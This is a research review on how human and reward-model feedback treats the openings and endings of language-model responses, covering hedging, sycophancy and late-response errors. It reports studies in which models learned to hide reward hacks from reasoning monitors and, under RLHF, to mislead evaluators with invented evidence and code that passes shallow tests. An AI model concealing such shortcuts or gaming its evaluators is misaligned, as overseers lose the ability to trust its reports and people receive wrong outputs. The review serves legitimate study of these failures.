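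Contradictions and other structural faults are hard to penalize with local rewards, just as they are hard for judges to mark as spans. If one sentence of a travel plan schedules a museum visit and another schedules a train journey at an overlapping time, sentence-level rewards must penalize one sentence, both or neither, and the choice is arbitrary.

A reward model may still detect the conflict if it processes the whole response before scoring the parts. The relevance model in Wu and colleagues' study did this, so it could in principle detect that a clause repeated a later one. Many reward models instead process text from left to right, as Yin and colleagues point out, and can't use later text when they score a token. When two sentences conflict, these models can mark only the second as faulty, even if the first is the mistake.

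Context also helps reward models catch repetition. In one answer about earthquakes, the language model kept repeating its last sentence. Yin and colleagues' segment-level reward model gave the repeats low rewards, while a token-level one still gave high rewards to some of the words in them. This is a single example, but every word in a repeated sentence can be true and relevant, so a reward model can't detect the repetition from those words alone.

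Missing information is even harder to handle, because a model can avoid a penalty on a false sentence by deleting the sentence. If training penalised the last sentence of pasta Answer B, the model could learn to write "longer", or to stop after discussing the boiling point and leave the question unanswered. For this reason, Wu and colleagues' completeness reward covers the whole answer. When they removed it, answers stayed concise and mostly accurate but left out relevant information.

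### A penalty on the part that mentions the fault

Deleting the sentence at least removes the false claim. A penalty on text that only mentions a fault can do worse, because a model can remove the mention and keep the fault. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its model of that name, describes such a case, involving reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty, in a small training run that was not part of any production model, fell on the reasoning that the model wrote before its solution.

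According to a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and left about 11 of them unmentioned. If shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as the suspicious features, the model would take 126 at the end and leave about 46 unmentioned. Someone who read only the reasoning would see much less talk of hacking while the solutions were getting worse.

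In a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. A human judge could create the same pressure by marking down the sentence in which a response admits that it skipped a test, because the fault is easiest to see there, even though it lies in the work the sentence describes.

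## Openings: how much of the preference signal comes early, and what happens to hedging

Judges rarely skip the opening of a response, and a language model generates the rest as a continuation of it. If preference labels mostly reflect the first few sentences, training on whole responses may mainly change how a model begins. Researchers have tested this by training on responses with the ends cut off. Others have studied whether judges penalize hedges, which are common in openings.

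### Training on the first half of each response

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the beginning of both responses in each preference pair and left the label unchanged. They trained reward models on the shortened pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of pairs where researchers already know which response is better. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model ranks the better response higher, so guessing would give about 50%.

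| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
| SHP (responses written by people) | 70.1 | 70.6 | 67.1 |

The first half of each response was about as useful as the whole. The first quarter was worse in every dataset, though only slightly for SHP.

Some category scores changed a lot, which the totals don't show. With half of each Skywork response, the score on ordinary chat fell from 80.7 to 73.2, while the score on reasoning rose from 70.4 to 77.7. With RLHFlow, the reasoning score rose from 59.8 to 83.7, which accounts for the whole rise in its total. It's odd that removing text helped that much. The reward model may have learned a misleading cue from the full responses, such as length, but the experiment can't confirm this, and the tables give no margins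 of error.

Qi and colleagues also used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Skywork. Its length-controlled win rate was 21.5 percent before training, 24.9 percent after training on full responses and 25.2 percent after training on first halves. Training on first quarters produced no gain, with a win rate of 21.1 percent. The useful signal may come early, but in this test it extended beyond the first sentence or two.

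Some results are hard to explain if reward models are checking the text for faults. For UltraFeedback, the researchers trained separate reward models on labels for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. The truthfulness model picked the right response 85 percent of the time when trained on full responses and 81 percent when trained on only the first fifth of each. The model trained on the first fifth can't have learned from false statements in the rest, so it probably learned that responses with certain openings tend to be more truthful.

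### Predicting a choice from the opening

An opening can predict a judge's choice even if the judge objected to something else. For example, if a strong model wrote one response and a weak model the other, the difference may be visible in any paragraph. Qi and colleagues always kept the beginning of each response. Training on second halves alone would show whether openings predict choices better than later text does.

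Cutting responses by percentage also preserves their relative length. Half of a 400-word response is four times as long as half of a 100-word response, so a reward model can learn that people chose the longer one without the ending of either. Formatting and tone are usually visible early too.

Some of the labels don't come from people. GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, and Skywork combines human and model judgments. SHP is better evidence about people, because people both wrote and ranked its responses. But those responses are Reddit comments ranked by votes, so voters didn't have to read two side by side and choose between them.

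In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed length as a clue by cutting both responses to the length of the shorter one. With DPO, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.9 to 24.7 percent for one base model and from 16.9 to 28.4 percent for another. For two models that were already instruction-tuned, the gains were only 4.5 and 1.3 points. All four models also wrote shorter answers than after standard DPO, so some of the improvement may come from not learning to write at length.

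Xiao and colleagues then measured the quality of openings directly. They cut 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various points, had a model finish each opening several times, and averaged a reward model's scores for the finished versions. The gap between chosen and rejected responses appeared early, then grew more and more slowly. This is useful evidence that a good start leads to a good answer, but the method can't detect a late error. If someone cut pasta Answer B just before "sooner", a competent model would probably write "longer", and the opening would get a high score.

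Truncation can also remove all the text that differs between two responses. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained small classifiers to predict human choices from a language model's internal activations. The pairs came from Anthropic's data, where both conversations are the same until the final reply. An earlier version of the work kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation, which made the two inputs identical in 615 of 8,000 test pairs. Another 34 pairs were identical to begin with. Counting all these ties as errors gave an accuracy of 56.5 percent, and counting them as half right gave 60.6 percent.

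The cut removed everything that distinguished the two replies, so the mistake isn't evidence that the endings of replies matter. But it shows that anyone who shortens conversations should check how many pairs of replies still differ.

Dividing a response by token frequency may be more useful than dividing it by position. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates very common tokens, such as "the", "is" and commas, from the rest. In Anthropic's data, 69 token types made up 55 percent of the text. The researchers gave edited responses to an existing ranking model and compared its rankings with the human labels.

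| Text given to the ranking model | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% |
| Common tokens removed | 61.4% |
| The same number of random tokens removed | 56.7% |
| Common tokens only | 51.7% |

Common tokens alone were almost useless for predicting the choice. They occur throughout a response, so this result doesn't show whether the signal comes early or late, but it suggests that most of the signal comes from less common words. Removing common tokens from the hedge that opens pasta Answer A would probably delete "it", "is" and "to" but leave words like "depend", "hard" and "general". As Saini and colleagues acknowledge, the edited texts are barely readable, so comparing the edited versions with each other is more informative than any single figure.

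### Why training changes the first words most

Even if judges cared equally about every sentence, training might change openings more than endings. Qi and colleagues compared a DPO-trained model with the version from before preference training, at each position in a response. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability:

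$$\text{KL}_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_{\text{DPO}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid x, y_{\lt t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{\lt t})}\right]$$

The divergence was high for the first tokens and much lower for later ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the preference signal is concentrated early.

A simpler explanation is that the opening shapes what follows, so changing it can change the rest of the answer. Suppose the original model opens with a hedge 60 percent of the time and with a direct answer 40 percent of the time, and training changes this to 20 and 80. The divergence at the opening is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. Once the answer has begun "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains", both models may continue in nearly the same way, so the divergence falls towards zero even though the whole answer has changed. Xiao and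 colleagues also found that models are much less certain about early tokens than later ones, which leaves more room for training to change them.

A similar pattern was already known in safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) described models whose safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a response. If such a model skips its usual opening, the rest of the response may be unsafe.

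This concentration can depend on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares how strongly standard DPO and a method that trains in stages suppress the tokens of unsafe responses. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method.

Where the preference signal falls also depends on the task. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that assigns a reward to each prefix of a response. When the researchers trained a model on mathematical reasoning, the reward gap between chosen and rejected solutions was concentrated in the middle and later parts, and by the end of training most of it was in the final portion. In contrast, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) reports that giving earlier tokens more weight produced better results than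 standard DPO on various benchmarks. A direct opening may reveal a lot about a chat answer, but two solutions to a mathematics problem can start the same way and differ only when one goes wrong.

### Do judges penalise hedges?

Hedged openings are a good test of what models learn from preference labels, because a judge could plausibly object to them or welcome them. The best-known evidence that judges object comes from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They searched four preference datasets, which developers had used to train an open reward model, for "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain it's".

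Weakeners appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of chosen ones. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so raters chose a text with a weakener about 47 percent of the time. Strengtheners appeared in 2.95 percent of rejected texts and 2.72 percent of chosen ones, so raters chose a text with a strengthener about 48 percent of the time. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9 percent less often than plain texts and 8 percent less often than texts with strengtheners.

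Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. The difference is statistically significant, but it is small and could have another cause. They also asked nine models multiple-choice questions, and answers with weakeners were right 32 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for answers with strengtheners. If hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, raters may have rejected some of them for their errors. The search also counted markers anywhere in a text, not just in its opening, and one of the four datasets was synthetic.

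The larger effect that Movva and colleagues found in Anthropic's data covers both expressing uncertainty and deflecting the question. Deflecting is a different fault from answering cautiously, because it leaves the user without an answer.

Reward models react to hedges much more strongly than these labels suggest. Zhou and colleagues gave the open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed only by the start of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and weakened openings means that a judge would choose the plain one 99.7 percent of the time, a far stronger preference for plain text than the raters showed.

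This is a rare test of openings on their own, but reward models don't usually score openings without answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a test that included answers. An unbiased reward model that knows the answer should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. But all the reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer contained a hedge.

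This gap between judges and reward models can carry over into language models trained on the reward models' scores. Zhou and colleagues found that base models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while models trained with RLHF did the opposite. Judges may therefore dislike hedges only slightly, or not at all, even if models trained on their choices hedge much less.

Hedged openings affect whether readers rely on an answer. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the start of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90 percent of the time after a plain opening or a strengthener, and to look the answer up about 90 percent of the time after a weakener. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people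 also relied too much on confident wording in every other language tested.

Relying less on a hedged answer doesn't necessarily mean liking it less, though. Someone who checks an answer after reading "I'm not sure" is using the hedge as intended, and may be glad it was there.

### When judges prefer softer wording

Judges may reward hedging when someone asks for personal advice. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 such requests from three preference datasets. The preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language, which includes hedges and suggestions phrased more softly than commands. Preferred and rejected responses did not detectably differ in whether they accepted the user's assumptions or suggested only indirect action.

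This seems to contradict the results of Zhou and colleagues, but the two studies count different things as hedges. "You might consider talking to your sister" softens a suggestion, whereas "I think the capital is Port Vila" expresses doubt about a fact, and a reader who wants a fact gains little from the politeness. Cheng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to identify indirect language and compared averages without isolating the effect of indirectness, so the preferred responses may have been more thoughtful in other ways.

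If judges reward softening mainly because they like agreement, they should also prefer responses that validate false or unsupported claims. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three sets of human comparisons. A language model rated each response on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

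| Dataset | More validating | Equal | Less validating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Some of this preference is reasonable, since users are often right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the first two datasets and 4 in the third. The datasets differed most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where the gap was 23.4 points in favour of validation in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators may explain part of the difference. People voting on a public website judge in a different role from people taking part in a study of diverse values.

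These studies all rely on responses that differ in many ways at once. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a more controlled method. A language model rewrote responses to add one feature, such as flattery or vagueness, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

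People chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. In the paper's example, the flattery is in the opening: "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Reward models also chose vague responses far more often than people did, and differed from the human majority in over half of the vagueness pairs. Across the five features tested, people were slightly less likely to choose a response with more of a feature (an average correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

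None of the five features was hedging, and the rewrites weren't limited to openings. A vague answer makes broad claims, whereas a hedged one may make a specific claim with a warning attached. Still, this is the best evidence here of how changes in wording affect human choices, and those effects look small.

An older study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), supports the same conclusion. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. No single feature changed the probability that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points.

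Judges seem to respond to what a hedge does in a particular answer. It can warn of real doubt, make advice easier to accept, or delay an answer the user wanted immediately. Counting hedging phrases lumps these three uses together, which may be why the average effects are so small. These results don't support a general rule that judges punish hedges or reward softening.

### Hedged corrections that readers miss

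A hedge can also change what readers learn from a response. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models, answering in five languages, replied to users who asked for search terms or reading on a topic but included a false statement in the request. The models pushed back in 65 percent of replies, often indirectly, for example by calling the statement controversial or an oversimplification.

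These replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. In 29 percent of all replies, the model both affirmed the statement and pushed back against it, usually with the affirmation first. A user might read that an idea is "excellent and insightful" before learning that it is wrong.

The researchers then showed such replies to 300 crowd workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person rated the accuracy of five false statements before and after reading a reply to each. Depending on the group, the replies contained explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or only affirmation.

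Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved beliefs in the right direction. Even then, only 47 percent of the English speakers' final ratings and 44 percent of the German speakers' marked the false statement as inaccurate. With indirect pushback, the figure was 29 percent for both groups. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed the statement first and then pushed back indirectly made a significant difference. The statements and replies differed between languages, so the difference isn't necessarily cultural.

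Late corrections don't fully explain the poor results, because the researchers limited the effect of position by using only replies in which the relevant kind of phrase appeared in the first fifth. Many people apparently had the correction near the top of the page but didn't take it in or didn't believe it. Their task was to pick out search terms, which also gave them a reason to skim everything else.

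The experiment didn't vary the position of the correction, so it doesn't show whether moving it to the first line would help. Explicit replies also contained several refuting phrases, while indirect ones had at most two lines of pushback, so repetition may explain some of the difference. The main measure was belief, not preference. A judge who missed an indirect correction couldn't have marked the reply down for it, but one who noticed it might have liked its tact.

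### Would finer feedback change how models open?

No published experiment seems to have varied the granularity of feedback and measured how the trained models begin their answers. Wu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues compared rewards for different units of text, but measured errors, quality and length. Qi and colleagues changed how much of each response the model learned from, but every label still came from a judgment of the whole response.

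DPO and training on marked errors would probably affect hedging differently. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response with a hedged opening, and the hedged response loses 530 times, roughly the rate Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose also that judges don't mind the hedges, and that hedged responses lose more often only because they contain more errors. DPO would make the hedges less likely in 530 pairs and more likely in 470, so the model would probably learn to hedge less. If judges marked the errors instead, and training penalised only the marked words, the hedges would receive little of the penalty.

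If judges disliked the hedges, both kinds of feedback should reduce them. Marks would probably need fewer examples, provided judges marked the hedges. Judges could also mark hedges they liked, as CH-Wang and colleagues' checklist allowed.

People can locate hedged wording fairly consistently if they have practised. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, two English-speaking annotators reached an F1 of 0.71 when they marked phrases of indirect pushback. The research team had first done several practice rounds and reduced seven categories to four, because some distinctions were too fine to apply reliably. Ordinary judges, marking whatever they like or dislike, would probably agree less.

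Researchers could test this directly by collecting both a choice and a set of marks from the same judges on the same pairs, then training one copy of a model on the choices and another on the marks. They could then count how often each copy opens with a hedge, separately for questions it answers correctly and questions it gets wrong. An overall count would not distinguish a model that has improved by no longer hedging about things it knows from one that has become more misleading by no longer hedging about things it doesn't know.

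## Endings: late errors and whether judges catch them

Judges skip more of a response as it goes on. This matters more for training if errors also become more common towards the end, as several studies of older models have found.

### Where errors fall in long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise long documents, then cut each summary into five equal parts. A language model broke the sentences into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A second model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the source supported each fact. The table shows the average ratings for long summaries of Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens.

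| | 1st fifth | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, main text | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, appendix | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Llama has two rows because the paper contradicts itself. Its appendix assigns the first row to GPT-4o mini and gives the second for Llama. In both rows, the last fifth of the summary scores about 10 points below the average of the other four. The first row looks like a gradual decline, but in the second the summary gets worse only in the last fifth.

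Mistral is a partial exception, with no steady decline. At six of the eight source lengths tested, the last fifth of its long summaries scored at least as well as the average of the rest. But at 8,000 tokens the last fifth was the worst, and in short summaries it scored below the average of the rest at seven of the eight lengths.

A closing sentence that correctly combines several passages could still score badly, because the rating model compares each fact with one piece of the source at a time and keeps the best match. Yang and colleagues also rated human-written summaries of news articles. The scores for these summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while scores for Llama's summaries of the same kind of article fell below 0.6 in the final segment. This suggests that the drop isn't inherent to summaries. But the human summaries in that dataset are lists of highlights, which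 don't need a general conclusion.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, found the same tendency in five models that summarised what several documents said about a topic. They counted any point that matched none of the reference points on the topic as a hallucination, even if it was a true statement about something else. They checked over 700 points by hand and found that most of the errors were failures to follow the instructions or points too generic to be useful. Some of the bad endings may therefore be padding rather than false statements.

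### Does the model lose track of the source?

Attention sets how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary grows, the model attends more to its own text and less to the document. They report attention weights nearly four times as high for Llama's last sentence as for its first or middle one, while Mistral's were similar for all three. This correlation comes from very few models, which also differ in many other ways.

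A revised version of the paper adds a more direct test using sliding-window attention, which lets each token draw only on a fixed stretch of text before it. Averaged over the eight source lengths, the last fifth of Qwen2.5-7B's long summaries scored about the same as the rest with this feature on and 2.7 points lower with it off. This result is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, because a window favours recent text, which near the end of a summary is mostly the model's own.

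They also tried four ways to improve Llama's endings, using sources of about 7,000 tokens.

| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Summarise the source in pieces, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Sparse attention | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| A version of Llama trained to write at length | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Decoding that favours the source | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

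Summarising in pieces nearly closed the gap, perhaps because the model never has to write a long summary of a long text in one go. Decoding that favours the source widened the gap, but only because it improved the earlier parts. The version trained for length wrote about four times as many words as ordinary Llama, so the last fifth of its output covers much later text.

### Running out of things the model knows

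Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people from memory at different lengths and checked the facts against Wikipedia and Google results. The model had no source to lose track of, but the share of supported facts still fell from 94.5 percent in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5 percent in those of about 500. If the first 100 words of the long biographies were as accurate as the short ones, and facts were equally dense throughout, the other 400 words would have an error rate of about 10.5 percent, almost twice the 5.5 percent of the short biographies. For descriptions of things other than people, accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

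Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations, all on biographies.

The first was error propagation, in which one mistake leads to others. They found that a false fact made the next fact slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no detectable effect on the facts after that. They then planted errors in first sentences, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. Accuracy in the rest of the biography was 91.2 percent after a planted error and 90.8 percent without one. Little else in a biography depends on a date of birth, so a wrong profession might cause more errors.

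The second was that accurate writing gets harder after a long stretch of text. GPT-4o wrote a section on the person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. Lengthening the first section from about 100 words to over 400 left the career section's accuracy at around 92.5 percent.

The third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, was that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use less reliable ones. They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, covering the same topics equally in both conditions. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher with two topics. For early life and career, it rose from 86.0 to 88.3 percent.

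Only the third explanation held up as a major cause. If it's right, late errors in answers from memory occur mainly because the model has been writing about one thing for too long, and a late paragraph on a fresh topic may be accurate. The explanation applies less well to summaries, where the facts are all in the source, although a model can run out of main points there too.

Errors described as "late" can appear quite early in a response. In GPT-4o's biographies, first sentences were 97.1 percent accurate, second sentences were 92.0 percent accurate, and all sentences after the first averaged 90.8 percent. Most of the drop had happened by the second sentence, so a judge who read only the first half of a biography would still encounter many of the errors.

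### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The evidence that factual accuracy declines towards the end of a response comes from older models. Even *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026), which reports one of the steepest declines, used LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023 that describes images. Of the objects the model mentioned in the first claim of a caption, 4.1 percent weren't in the image, compared with 17.9 percent in the fourth and later claims.

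For stronger models, the closest evidence comes from fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used another model to look for contradictions. The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, and they tended to appear around the middle. Beginnings had few partly because there was little earlier text to contradict, but that doesn't explain why endings also had fewer than the middle. GPT-5, the best model, averaged 0.09 contradictions per story, or about one in every eleven stories. These results cover only contradictions within stories, so they don't show where current models make false statements about the world.

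Newer models sometimes repeat a mistake from an earlier answer. *HalluHard* (2026) counted how many wrong references from a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, or 20 percent, while GPT-5 repeated 5 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 4 percent. However, a judge who caught the mistake the first time should recognise it when it reappears.

In mathematics, errors often start early. *Re²* (2026) reports that most wrong solutions had already gone off course in their first fifth.

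### Do judges catch errors near the end?

A direct test would plant the same error at different places in a text and count how many people find it. The closest results come from tests of models, or concern people's fatigue over a whole job rather than within a single text.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well language models find errors in financial documents. They did best on errors in the last third of a document and worst on those in the middle. The paper compares this to the human tendency to remember the first and last items in a list. But a person, unlike a model, can stop reading before the end, so people could easily do worst there.

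*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, while agreement between annotators fell. The paper treats long runs as a sign that people had stopped thinking about each label, although later batches could also have contained more texts of the same kind. Tired judges might skip more endings, but the study did not measure how the annotators read the texts.

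### Training on approval that judges give in a hurry

If judges miss errors, training can make the problem worse. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with two tasks. In one, a seven-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program, and computing students had ten minutes to test it.

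The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one based on human judgments of similar arguments and one on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output as correct. It includes only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

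| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but the models hardly improved at the tasks. The evaluators made no less effort after training, since they still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often.

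The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the students' own tests.

In the paper's examples, the model states its wrong choice in the first sentence and then defends it, so these results don't show that people missed the errors because they came late. The evaluators had trouble checking the answer against the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. To read all of it in three minutes, they would have had to read over 1,200 words a minute. A judge who has no time to check a response can read all of it carefully and still approve it when it is false.

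### From whole-response labels to uncorrected endings

These findings could form a causal chain in which judges don't read endings, so their labels don't penalise late errors, and training therefore never removes them. The evidence is stronger for some links than for others.

1. Errors are more common later in long responses. This is shown for some older models that wrote summaries, biographies and image captions. It's untested for factual answers from current models.
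2. Judges read endings less. This is shown for medium and long answers, but on short answers judges gave the ending a lot of attention.
3. Judges therefore miss more late errors than early ones. This is plausible but untested. A judge may skip an ending only because she has already found a decisive fault, and one who reads the ending may still fail to check it.
4. The labels then say little about late errors. This is plausible. Reward models that Qi and colleagues trained on the first halves of responses did about as well as those trained on whole responses, which is what one would expect if labels said little about second halves. But it could also mean that good beginnings and good endings usually go together.
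5. Training on these labels leaves late errors in place, or adds to them. Wen and colleagues show that training can increase people's acceptance of wrong outputs, but whether it affects late errors in particular is untested. If both responses in a pair have equally bad endings, a judge who ignores the endings gives no signal about them. If only the chosen response has a bad ending, DPO makes that ending more likely.
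6. Feedback on sentences or spans would correct the endings. This is untested. Wen and colleagues suggest studying whether finer feedback is harder to mislead. The format would probably matter, because a judge who has to rate every sentence must at least look at the last one, while a judge who highlights freely can still stop halfway.

The third link matters most, since the argument about endings depends on it.

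### Late errors without any judges

The main alternative is that late errors come from the way models generate text and would appear without any preference labels. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, provide the best evidence for this. They had models write 500 biographies and labelled each fact as correct or incorrect. They then looked for the point k in each biography that best separated correct facts from incorrect ones:

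$$\text{drift score} = \max_k \ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share correct in the first } k \text{ facts} + \text{share incorrect in the rest}\right)$$

If 88 percent of the facts before the split are correct and 78 percent of those after it are incorrect, the score is 0.83. A biography with all its correct facts first would score 1.

The base version of LLaMa2-70B, which had no preference training, scored 0.78 on average, and the chat version, which Meta trained with RLHF, scored 0.77. If judges' neglect of endings were the main cause of late errors, the chat version should have scored higher.

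The comparison is imperfect because the two versions had different prompts and the score is a crude measure. Since the score is calculated at the best possible split, even errors in random order usually score above 0.5, which leaves less room for models to differ. The separation was statistically significant in only a little over 40 percent of the base model's biographies. The score also measures how cleanly correct and incorrect facts separate, not the number of errors.

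In these biographies, too, the errors often began early. In 37 percent of them, the best split fell within the first tenth of the facts. Stopping the base model at the best split each time would have raised the share of correct facts from 45 to 82 percent, but cut the number of facts per biography from 44 to about 10. That point can't be identified in advance, but stopping the text once the end-of-text token was among the five most likely next tokens raised accuracy to 58 percent, with about 14 facts per biography.

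Stopping early helps avoid late errors, so preference labels could increase them even if judges read every word. If judges or reward models favour longer answers, training pushes the model to write further past what it knows well, and the extra text contains more errors. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, whole-response rewards made answers 47 percent longer. Sentence rewards made them longer still, so feedback on smaller units wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

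The two accounts are compatible, since generation may produce the late errors and labels may fail to remove them. To see how much the labels contribute, researchers could measure errors by position in the same model before and after preference training, using the same prompts and holding answer length fixed. The figures below are invented.

| Share of facts that are wrong | First fifth | Last fifth |
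|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10% | 20% |
| After, if judges catch errors everywhere | 5% | 10% |
| After, if judges miss late errors | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, training hasn't made any ending worse, but the last fifth now has four times as many errors as the first fifth, up from twice as many. That alone wouldn't prove that the ratio rose because judges skipped the endings, since late errors may be harder to remove for other reasons, such as gaps in the model's knowledge. Researchers would also need to train a second copy of the model on labels from judges who had to uncover every sentence before choosing. If that copy's endings improved more, how much the judges read would be part of the explanation.
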